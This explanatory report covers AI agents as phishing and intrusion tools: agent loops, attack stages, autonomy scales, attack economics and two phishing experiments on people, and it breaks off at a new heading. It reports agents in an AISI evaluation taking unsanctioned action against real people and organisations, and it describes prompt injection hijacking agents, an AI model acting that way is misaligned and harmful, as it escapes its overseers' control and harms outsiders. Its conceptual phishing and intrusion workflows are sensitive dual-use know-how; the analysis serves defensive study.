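# AI agents with internet and command-line access as a phishing and intrusion threat

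## What an agent is, and what phishing and intrusion involve

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, read the results and choose what to do next. A language model on its own only produces text, but when it is connected to a web browser, a mailbox and a command line, its text can open pages, send emails and change files. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and maintain servers.

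Criminals and spies can use the same abilities. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain access or secrets, and intrusion means breaking into an organisation's computers. Both consist largely of reading, writing and typing commands, and until recently people had to do most of that work. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks, a group with likely links to China used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations in September 2025. It was the first reported espionage campaign that an AI system largely ran. Attackers can also target agents, because an outsider who puts text where an agent will read it may be able to direct the agent's actions.

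### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, which Bolin calls the harness and others call the scaffold, assembles a prompt containing the user's goal, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the machine. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. Because the model can't operate the computer directly, the scaffold carries out each tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

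For example, a small firm's website goes down, and the owner tells an agent to find the fault and fix it. The model first requests a command that checks whether the web server is running, and the output shows that the server stopped overnight because the disk was full. The model then requests a list of the largest files, which are years of old logs. It has the scaffold compress them, restart the server and open the home page in a browser to check that it loads. The page loads, so the model writes the owner a short note and the loop ends.

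The owner never mentioned the disk. A fixed script would probably have restarted the program, failed, and stopped. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow a path that a programmer wrote in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. The difference matters for break-ins because an attacker rarely knows beforehand what a network looks like inside.

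The loop also has weaknesses. The prompt grows with every step, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window). An agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single job, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary once it passes a set length. Anthropic also warns that errors can compound, since each step builds on the last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed research up to early 2026, found these weaknesses in attacks, where agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and got stuck on simple errors.

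### What the tools open up

An agent with a browser can search for people and companies, read public pages, fill in forms and sign in to websites. An agent with access to a mailbox can read old emails, which show who deals with whom and in what tone, and send messages in the owner's name. Many online services reset forgotten passwords by email, so whoever controls a mailbox can often take over other accounts.

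The shell is the text interface through which people and programs run commands on a computer. It is the broadest tool of the four because a command can start almost anything the computer can do, such as installing software, changing files or connecting to other machines. Stored credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens saved on a machine. An agent that can read them can often enter other systems without breaking through any security, and the login looks normal.

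A scaffold can narrow all this, commonly with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. Sandboxes often cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a safe agent needs safely designed prompts, tools and environment as well as a safe model.

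### Phishing

In a phishing message, the attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm, and asks them to do something like type a password into a fake login page, open a harmful attachment or approve a payment. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends the same text to thousands of people and relies on a few responding. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient and takes more work, because the attacker has to find out who the person is, who they report to and what they are expecting to receive.

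Researchers usually measure phishing by its click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. After clicking, a recipient may still not enter a password, and the attacker still has to use whatever they obtain to break in. The click rate therefore measures how persuasive a message is, but it is a poor guide to how many break-ins would follow.

### The stages of an intrusion

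Phishing is one way into a network, and getting in is only part of an intrusion. The standard catalogue of what attackers do is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is an attacker's goal, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The part of ATT&CK that covers ordinary company networks has 15 tactics. The table gives MITRE's definition of each, with an everyday illustration.

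| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Reading staff names on a company's website |
| Resource Development | Obtain what the operation needs | Renting a server |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | Signing in with a phished password |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Starting a harmful program on a clerk's laptop |
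| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Creating an extra user account |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Going from ordinary user to administrator |
| Stealth | Appear as normal activity | Working under a real employee's name |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools | Switching off a virus scanner |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Finding a password in a saved file |
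| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out | Listing the machines on it |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the network | Going from the laptop to a file server |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | Pulling together customer records |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines | Sending them instructions from outside |
| Exfiltration | Steal the data | Copying the records to an outside server |
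| Impact | Disrupt or destroy | Locking files and demanding a ransom |

Security specialists often speak of an intrusion chain, which runs from reconnaissance through gaining access and spreading to other systems to theft or damage. In practice, attackers skip some stages and return to others. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that an attacker can use information from reconnaissance to plan the first entry, to decide what to go after once inside, or to guide more reconnaissance.

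Much of the damage from an intrusion depends on lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. An accounts clerk's laptop seldom holds anything worth a ransom, but the backup server might, and the attacker reaches it using passwords and connections found along the way.

The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under the tactics for company networks, and adds techniques that involve AI. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so texts from before that month list 14 tactics. The catalogue is mainly useful for comparing campaigns. MITRE's entry for the 2025 espionage campaign lists techniques such as scanning, account discovery and the use of stolen logins, and an analyst can compare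 that list with one from a campaign that humans ran by hand. Nearly all of the techniques in the 2025 campaign are older than AI agents.

### Flaws, exploits and authorised attacks

Attackers who don't phish their way in often use a flaw in software. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. If the flaw has no patch yet, it is a zero-day, and defenders can only limit the harm until the software's maker releases a patch. An n-day is a flaw that is public and patched but still open on systems whose owners haven't installed the patch. N-days take less skill to use than zero-days because someone else has already found the flaw, but the attacker has to act before the system's owner installs the patch.

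Organisations also pay for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Testers have long used software such as Nessus, which scans for known flaws, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes these tools as passive instruments that give mostly predictable results from fixed signatures and scripts, whereas an agent can change its tactics as it goes. Developers now publish ready-made agent frameworks for penetration testing, but these frameworks cannot check that the user has permission to attack a system.

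Researchers often test what an agent can do in a cyber range, a closed network built for staging attacks without harming anybody. A range may have several machines, fake user accounts and a file to steal. How closely it resembles a real company's network depends on what its builders include, and above all on whether anyone is defending it.

### Advice, supervision and unattended operation

The phrase "AI-run attack" covers very different divisions of labour. In the least automated case, a human attacker asks a model for advice, such as what an error message means or how a piece of software works, and then types every command. In supervised operation, the agent does the work and a human approves the key steps. In unattended operation, a human sets the goal and the agent does the rest.

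Published scales make finer distinctions, and their level numbers do not match. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has five levels. At L2 a person approves each action, at L3 the person sets limits in advance and can halt the system while it runs, and at L4 people learn what the system did afterwards or not at all. Both L2 and L3 are forms of supervision. By contrast, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at its "Level 3", and those systems largely run without human approval. Defensive systems more often keep a human checkpoint. Bengio and colleagues give a plausible reason for such a gap: defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools, while attackers do not have this concern.

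Two recent papers probably mean different things by "fully autonomous." *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined 12 popular open-source attack-testing agents, all designed for full autonomy. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites 2025 work stating that no fully autonomous agents are in operation. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a six-level scale whose top level, still an aspiration, is a system that handles every security task in all conditions with no human involved. An agent that works through one target overnight while its user sleeps falls far short of that level, but it is still unattended in the sense that matters to the victim.

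Autonomy is also separate from skill, as *Defining AI Agents* states explicitly. An agent can run unattended for days without breaking into anything, while one that a human checks now and then can do severe damage. By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign and humans stepped in at critical decisions, so the operation was lightly supervised. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system carried out alone from start to finish. That statement became outdated quickly, so anyone quoting it should give the date.

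### Two different threats

The threat described so far is an attacker using an agent. A second threat is an attacker turning a legitimate agent against its owner, chiefly through prompt injection, which means planting text in what the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate lines of research, one on using agents for attack and defence and the other on the security of agents themselves.

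An attacker could run an agent like the one that repaired the web server against the firm from outside, but would have to find a way in. Even an attacker without an AI model could try to hijack the firm's own agent, which already has a shell and the owner's passwords.

The remedies also differ. A company that sells access to a model can watch for attackers among its customers and close their accounts, unless they use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Closing accounts doesn't help when an agent is hijacked, because the account belongs to an honest customer. Limiting what the agent is allowed to read and do helps instead. The Singapore Consensus notes a number of security concerns about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in 2026.

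Xu and colleagues point out that the two threats are connected, because as agents become more capable, they become both more useful to attackers and more destructive if hijacked. Some incidents fit neither category well. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

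### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help in judging how serious the threat is, and each covers a different part of it. Reasoning about costs and chains of steps can show where an agent should save an attacker labour, but not whether it has done so. Experiments on people measure whether recipients fall for a message. Skill tests, such as those on cyber ranges, measure what an agent can do under set conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests can overstate ability if the model saw the test material in training, or understate it if the testers failed to get the best out of the model. When test agents reach real systems, as AISI's did, the results can show whether the skill carries over to networks that weren't built for practice, and whether the testers' barriers hold. Case reports of criminal and state use establish that something happened at least once, but they usually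 come from a company that saw only its own part of it. Counts across many attackers and attacks come closest to showing how common the practice is, but attacks may rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and better detection alone can increase the count. Evidence on defences covers which measures stop an agent, for how long, and how much they interfere with legitimate work.

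## How an agent works through a phishing campaign and an intrusion

Phishing campaigns and intrusions are both long series of small tasks, some of which criminals automated well before language models existed. Bulk mailers, network scanners and password guessers are very fast when an attacker can treat every target alike, but they are little help when somebody has to read something unfamiliar and decide what to do about it. An agent can take over that reading and deciding, so it greatly changes the stages that depend on them and hardly changes the rest.

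### Phishing, from research to results

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ran most of a campaign using models from 2024. For each person on a list, the tool searched for them, wrote a profile, drafted an email from the profile, sent the email and recorded whether the person clicked.

The research stage starts with a name and perhaps an employer. The agent searches the web, opens some results, decides whether each page is about the right person and uses what it finds to choose its next search. Two to five sources were usually enough. Older programs could harvest email addresses from web pages, but they couldn't link a staff page, a conference programme and a running club's newsletter to the same person. Agents also get this wrong, especially with common names, and then the email uses details about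 someone else. Heiding and colleagues report accurate profiles in 88 per cent of cases, but their participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find. An agent given only a list of names would probably make more mistakes.

The profile lists details such as current projects, interests and colleagues, and the model uses it to find a pretext, a believable reason to write. Models sometimes invent a plausible detail to fill a gap, such as a project the person never joined. A recipient who spots a false detail is probably more suspicious than one who gets a bland message.

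Mail-merge software could already put a name and a company into a fixed text, but a model writes a different message for every recipient, in the recipient's own language. Filters that look for the same wording in many mailboxes therefore find fewer matches. In this experiment, the researchers still wrote the model's instructions on what a persuasive email should contain.

An agent adds least to the sending stage, because ordinary mailing software already did that job and a mail provider that distrusts the sender's address will block a well-written message as readily as a clumsy one. But the agent can learn from the results. Each email in the experiment carried its own link, so the tool could record which drafts had worked.

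Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that everyone who answers a scam email takes up a great deal of the scammer's time. He argues that an absurd story therefore helps the scammer, because it puts off everybody except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. A model can now keep up hundreds of conversations at once for very little money. If Herley's explanation is right, scammers who use one no longer need the absurd story, and their scams should become more believable. In a long conversation, however, the agent may contradict something it wrote a week before, once the early messages have dropped out of its context window.

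In the last stage, the agent uses what the victim gave away, such as a mailbox password. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that malicious software could pick out the contacts over whom the victim has authority and write to them in the victim's style. They did not build such software, and the phishing experiment ended once the target clicked, so neither provides evidence of how well an agent would do at this stage.

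### Intrusion, from mapping to sorting

An attacker breaking into a network first finds out which of its computers can be reached from the internet and what software they run. Scanners have done this for decades. Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that scanning is already automated, that stolen files move at the speed of the network, and that encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a human or an AI gives the command. An agent's advantage at this stage is in interpreting the scan results. It might notice that a server is named after a branch office that closed years ago, and guess that nobody maintains the server.

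Next the attacker chooses a weakness. A scanner can return hundreds of possible flaws, many of which don't apply. An agent can sort them by reading the published description of each flaw, comparing it with what it knows about the machine and putting the most promising first. But it can also misread a version number or report a flaw that doesn't exist.

When testing the weakness, an agent benefits most from being able to change course where a fixed script would stop. It reads each error message, works out what it probably means and tries something else, which is how human intruders spend much of their working day.

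But an agent can retry while repeating the mistake that made it fail. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already had a foothold in a practice network and had to reach a protected file elsewhere on it. Several assumed that the password for one account would also work for a different account in another part of the network. When the login failed, they switched tools but kept using the same password. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gave up on extracting credentials, tried common passwords across many accounts instead, and completed the task.

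Once inside, the agent looks for stored credentials and uses them to reach other machines. Older tools could search for text formatted like a password, but a model can also recognise one described in a sentence like "same login as last year, just change the number". The agent then has to remember which password belongs to which account on which machine, and it may lose track after a few hundred steps.

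An agent spreads by repeating the earlier stages from each new position. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread without human help since the 1980s, but they generally use the same few methods everywhere. As Lohn notes, a defence that stops one such attempt will typically stop all of them. An agent can try a different route on each machine, but this leaves more traces because every failed login and unnecessary scan may end up in a log. Human attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

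In the last stage, the attacker must work out what the stolen data is worth. Carlini and colleagues compared a language model with a conventional scanning tool at this task, using the Enron emails, half a million messages from 150 employees of the bankrupt American energy company, as a stand-in for stolen mail. The scanning tool found a little over 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were passwords. The language model found more than 600, and over 95 per cent of its finds were correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the older tool $1.50, so the extra passwords had to be worth about 40 cents each to justify the expense. The model also found things that no pattern search could, such as signs of an executive's affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use.

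### Planner and worker agents

A long intrusion produces far more text than fits in one agent's context window, so developers often divide the job between a planner, which keeps the overall goal and a short record of the facts, and workers, which each get one task.

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Canada's National Research Council built for testing. The planner receives a goal, such as copying a certain file from a certain machine, and a few starting facts. It breaks the goal into ordered tasks and gives each one a reason and a test of success. A worker turns the task into commands, runs them and returns the output and any errors. Another agent, the judge, checks the output against the test to decide whether the task succeeded. The planner saves whatever the judge confirms, then moves on, tries the task another way or stops.

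With this arrangement, a worker can read thousands of lines of output and return a two-sentence summary, and the planner can run several workers at once. But anything a worker leaves out of its summary is unavailable to the other agents, and a mistake in the planner's record affects every task that follows.

The judge that is supposed to prevent such mistakes also makes errors of its own. In the later study of the same system, Lohrasbi and colleagues found that judges accepted a program having started as proof that it was working. They had another model score how cautious the judges' explanations were, from 0 to 1. Explanations of failures averaged 0.92, and explanations of successes only 0.70. The judge ran on the same model as the planner, so the two probably shared some blind spots.

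The study also compared agents that made their own plans with agents that followed a human expert's plan. Five language models reviewed the logs from the simpler of two scenarios. The most common problem they identified was badly constructed commands when an expert had supplied the plan (18 of 30 reviews), and unchecked assumptions when the agent had broken down the task itself (25 of 30). These figures come from each tested model's best run, mostly with models from late 2025, in a network that nobody was defending, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often current agents make them.

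### Why retries matter so much

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another, the attack succeeds with probability p^n. One cyber range that researchers use to test agents has a 32-step attack. Even with a 70 per cent chance of success at each step, an attack of that length would succeed with probability 0.7^32, or about 1 in 90,000.

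If the agent can retry each step and a single try succeeds with probability *q*, then all of *k* independent tries fail with probability (1−q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−q)^k. Three tries raise the chance of completing a step from 70 to 97.3 per cent, even though the model is no better at any single try. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.973^32, or about 42 per cent.

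The agent must, however, keep track of which steps it has completed. Lohn calculates that if a chain succeeds with probability p^n, an attacker who starts from the beginning each time will succeed at least once in *N* independent attempts with probability 1−(1−p^n)^N. In the 32-step example, that attacker would need nearly 49,000 attempts to reach the same 42 per cent. An attacker who retries only the failed step makes at most 96 tries. A scaffold that records progress reliably can therefore matter as much as a more capable model.

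Real tries aren't independent. For example, some agents kept changing tools while using the same wrong password. The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps under several assumptions, all invented for illustration. Every row assumes that a single try succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

| Assumption | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| One try per step | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Two independent tries per step | 5% |
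| Three independent tries per step | 42% |
| Three tries, but a third of first-try failures come from a mistake that every retry repeats | 2% |
| Three independent tries, each with a 1% risk of alerting a defender who ends the attack | 27% |
| Three independent tries, each with a 5% risk of alerting such a defender | 5% |

If even a small share of mistakes recur on every attempt, retrying loses most of its benefit. Links between steps can also help the attacker. An administrator's password may open ten machines in a row, and a badly run network tends to be weak everywhere, so some targets are far easier than p^n suggests and others are close to impossible. The formula is useful for seeing which factors matter, but not for predicting whether a particular company will be broken into.

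### What a success costs

An attacker can tolerate a high failure rate if each attempt is cheap, because the expected cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. In an invented example, an agent costs $6 in model fees and server rent for each small firm it attacks and gets into 2 firms in 100, so each break-in costs $6 / 0.02 = $300. A hired human intruder gets into 20 firms in 100 but costs $200 per firm, or $1,000 per break-in.

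Carlini and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that invented results hardly matter to criminals. If 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value, whereas a hospital or a bank could never accept software with that error rate. The argument holds when a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt, but a false report of success adds the expense of checking it. If the agent in the example reports 10 break-ins per 100 firms when only 2 are real, and a person spends $15 worth of time checking each report, the cost per real break-in rises from $300 to $375. A failed attempt may also alert the victim, and the attacker may then lose the target altogether.

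### Mass attacks and tailored attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in several papers why so few people come to harm online when so many ignore basic precautions. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he answered that attackers have to choose between reach and effort. The cost of a scalable attack, such as ordinary phishing, barely depends on how many people it reaches. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) expresses this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), meaning that attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes him advising anyone in that position to "attack everyone as often as possible."

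The effort needed for a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. Herley classes spear phishing as non-scalable. To make up for reaching fewer people, the attacker has to pick victims worth much more than average, and there aren't many. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, according to the 2010 paper, because a few very rich people pull the average up. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. This may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would take far more work than the accounts are worth.

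An agent could look up personal details about each target, such as their dogs. Carlini and colleagues make roughly this point when they argue that language models could make attacks both broad and deep. They apply it to software as well. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular products and mostly left obscure ones alone. If models make simple flaws in obscure programs cheap to find, having few users no longer protects those programs.

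The trade-off shrinks but doesn't disappear, because each extra person still costs something in model fees. By Herley's definition, spear phishing by agent is therefore still non-scalable, though the cost per person is very small. According to a formula in his 2012 paper, if an attack costs *C* per person and a successful one brings a net gain of *G*, attacking everybody is profitable when the share of people who would yield that gain exceeds C/(G+C). With an invented gain of $1,000, if each tailored attempt costs $20 of somebody's time, at least 1 person in 51 has to be a profitable victim. At 20 cents, about 1 in 5,000 is enough, so an agent can profitably target people who weren't worth a criminal's time.

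Cheap attempts also make it less important to pick the right victims, the task Herley thought targeted attackers were worst at. If 1 person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible trait about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and few traits are that informative. An agent that reads everything public about a person may choose somewhat better, but public pages rarely show whether someone will fall for a trick or whether their bank will reverse the payment.

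### Cheap labour, cash and noise

Even if criminals can hire people for very little, tailored phishing emails are much cheaper to produce with an AI tool, according to a profit model built by Heiding and colleagues. The model assumes that each email takes an expert 30 minutes and a person running the tool one minute. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the expert's email costs about $17.30 in time and fees and the tool's about 63 cents, a ratio of 28 to 1. At the global average wage of $2.25, the costs are about $1.14 and 9 cents, or 13 to 1. However, the team tested how long research takes by hand on only four profiles, and these costs exclude the estimated 260 hours of skilled work needed to build the tool. With that work included, an attacker on global wages breaks even only after about 9,900 targets if a middling share of clicks bring in money, and after about 46,000 if few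 do.

Turning access into money is a harder problem for the economic argument. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concluded that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, was the bottleneck for the whole business, citing the very low prices of stolen credentials as evidence. An agent that steals ten times as many passwords does little for a gang with the same number of mules. If cashing in on each break-in in the invented example above costs another $2,000, whether an agent or a human carried it out, the agent's saving over the human intruder falls from about 60 per cent to about 20 per cent.

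The profit model can't settle the matter, because it takes the share of clicks that bring in money from conversion rates in ordinary online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35 per cent, and leaves out the time spent collecting the money. Heiding and colleagues say this probably makes their profit estimates too high. But collecting the money has become less of a bottleneck since Herley wrote, because ransomware victims pay the attacker directly and criminals can get ready-made tools for running the extortion. An AI model that finds the most embarrassing file on a computer could raise the ransom further. Spies don't face this bottleneck, because they want the stolen information itself.

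The remaining objection is that large numbers of attacks attract attention. Herley noted that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals. Tailored messages are harder to spot because a warning about one does little to help people recognize the next, although defenders can still connect them through shared servers and payment accounts. Inside a network, an agent's chance of succeeding before somebody notices depends on how many tries it needs.

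Lohn models this with attackers who learn. Once an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for that attacker, but each attempt risks detection, and if the defender detects one, they repair everything. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take 20 attempts on average to break, with a 5 per cent chance of detection per attempt. The chance that even one attacker gets through is below 5 per cent, and doubling the chance of detection reduces it to about 1 in 100 million.

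Speed also matters in his model. If defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ, and the intruder takes time τ to overcome each defence, the chance of passing *n* defences unnoticed is e^(−λτn). With five defences and λτ equal to 1, that chance is 0.7 per cent. It rises to 8 per cent if the agent works twice as fast, and returns to 0.7 per cent if defenders also double their rate of discovery. Defenders can also slow the intruder, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins.

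Lohn's results are encouraging for defenders, but they depend on each defence being a separate obstacle. Many organisations have fewer separate defences than they think. If an agent finds an administrator's password in a saved file, fifteen security products that all accept that administrator's account offer little more protection than one.

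## Experiments on people: phishing and persuasion

Two research teams have tested personalised, AI-written phishing emails on real people. In one experiment, 54 per cent of recipients clicked the link, and in a far larger one about 10 per cent did. Other researchers have studied phone calls and text conversations, which matter more for fraud than for breaking into networks.

### A test on 101 volunteers

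The 54 per cent figure comes from Heiding and colleagues. They recruited people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. On the sign-up form, the team described the phishing emails as targeted marketing emails, and it explained the deception afterwards.

The team randomly split the 101 participants into four groups. The control group got an edited spam message about a research workshop. The second group got an email written by the team's own phishing experts, offering a place on a research project. The third group got emails produced entirely by the tool, which used two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o to research each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. The fourth group got emails from the same tool, but two of the researchers checked them first and could change them.

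The click rates were 12 per cent for the spam, 54 per cent for both the experts' email and the automated emails, and 56 per cent for the checked ones. With about 25 people in each group, a single click changes the rate by four percentage points. The automated emails got 14 clicks from 26 people and the experts' got 13 from 24, so the automated emails could be anywhere from about 26 points worse to about 26 points better. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take nearly 400 people per group. The automated emails' lead over spam is much more certain, since even the low end of its plausible range is 17 points.

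The comparison with human experts has two other weaknesses. The experts wrote one email and sent it to all 24 people in their group, while the tool wrote a new one for each recipient. The shared email worked because everybody in the group had some connection to a university, and Heiding and colleagues expect it would do badly with a more mixed audience. A formatting mistake also made the link extend over the rest of the text in 11 of the 24 emails. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct version. The difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the experts' 54 per cent click rate is too high.

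Human checking made little difference, as the AI groups with and without it each recorded 14 clicks. The researchers changed the wording of 48 per cent of the emails they checked, usually by only a few words, and corrected the background research in 8 per cent. Checking and editing took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per message. Of the profiles the tool produced, 88 per cent were accurate, 8 per cent covered the right person but held little of use, and 4 per cent described somebody else.

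Among people who explained their reaction, about 40 per cent in the AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group and none in the control group. People who were suspicious most often gave the sender as the reason.

### A test on a university's whole staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested all 7,741 staff members of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory security training, so staff did not volunteer and could not opt out. A week before the first email, the university told staff that an exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious.

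The team started with only email addresses. A web search found public information linked to 4,010 of them, or 52 per cent. For each of these people, the software downloaded the first five search results, extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile, picked a fictional sender from a list and drafted an email. Every address went through the same steps, so this was a workflow, not an agent. It ran on small open-weight models from late 2024 and early 2025, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The researchers read all the emails before sending them and removed four inappropriate ones.

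The software's emails went to 3,310 people. Another 100, picked at random, got emails from a senior researcher with phishing experience, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else got one of two generic messages, either a password-reset notice like those the university had used in earlier exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

Recipients clicked on 3.9 per cent of the generic emails, with little difference between those written by a human and those written by a model. They clicked on 10.0 per cent of the AI-personalised emails (10.4 per cent of those delivered) and 24.2 per cent of the researcher's emails.

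In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalising phishing emails by AI raised the click rate about 1.8 times, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.5. This estimate uses a fairer comparison than the paper's own figure of 2.74. It compares the AI-personalised emails with generic ones sent to 600 people who also had public information, where 5.9 per cent of delivered emails got a click. The 2.74 figure overstates the effect, mainly because most of the generic emails it counts went to staff about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less in general. It also appears to include the emails that the human researcher wrote.

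More public information did not make people easier to fool. The AI emails got clicks from 12.7 per cent of people with short profiles, 12.1 per cent of those with medium-length profiles and only 6.3 per cent of those with the longest. In that last group, generic emails did almost as well, at 5.5 per cent. The team's explanation is that the models paraphrased the long profiles and lost the concrete details that make an email seem personal. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 17 per cent for the longest profiles and 18 per cent for the others. People with long public profiles may also get more unsolicited invitations from strangers and be warier of them. The results for the generic emails can't rule this out, because neither of the two generic emails was that kind of invitation.

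### Why 54 per cent and 10 per cent can both be right

The table shows the results of both experiments. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the number of clicks using Wilson's method. The Braunschweig figures count only delivered emails.

| Experiment | Email | Clicks | Click rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Edited spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
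| | Experts' shared email | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| | AI-personalised | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| | AI-personalised, human check | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, all recipients | 144 of 3,653 | 3.9% | 3.4–4.6% |
| | Generic, recipients with public information | 32 of 547 | 5.9% | 4.2–8.1% |
| | AI-personalised | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| | Human-personalised | 24 of 99 | 24% | 17–34% |

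The volunteers were about five times as likely as the Braunschweig staff to click on an AI-personalised email. Some of that gap has nothing to do with AI, because the volunteers also clicked on ordinary spam about twice as often as comparable staff clicked on generic emails. The rest comes from personalisation, which multiplied the volunteers' click rate by 4.7 and the staff's by 1.8. This split is rough because the volunteers' baseline rests on three clicks.

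The volunteers were probably more inclined to click than the staff in Braunschweig. They had signed up to receive emails from a study, and a student or researcher might be pleased to hear about a research project. The Braunschweig staff included administrators and technicians, went through regular phishing training and had just been warned. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more often. They also cite a study of about 36,700 people by Weinz and others, in which AI-written emails with no personalisation got click rates above 30 per cent, particularly at smaller companies. The choice of recipients can evidently matter more than personalisation.

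The two studies also used different software. In the first, volunteers had already supplied their university and field, and a large commercial model then searched the web until it had enough information. The team did a lot of testing to develop its writing instructions, which ran to more than 2,000 characters. In the Braunschweig study, the software had to work from an email address and five web pages. Czybik and colleagues fine-tuned the small model that wrote the emails on invented examples from GPT-4o, but they avoided elaborate instructions and regard their click rates as a lower bound. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their own models had.

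The two experiments also compared AI with human experts in different ways, which may be why their results seem to disagree. The volunteers got either an individual email from a strong model or a mass email from an expert. In Braunschweig, a weak model and an expert both wrote individual emails from the same kind of material, and the expert did more than twice as well. Neither experiment compared a strong model with an expert writing individual emails, which is the comparison that would settle whether AI matches human experts.

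Earlier results are also inconclusive. In a 2023 experiment by some of the researchers behind the volunteer study, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44 per cent, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques had rates of up to 79 per cent. The same team judged that 25 per cent of the AI emails from 2023 needed no changes, compared with 71 per cent in 2024. If those ratings are fair, AI has been catching up, and the results from the small models in Braunschweig are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

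### What people say they would do

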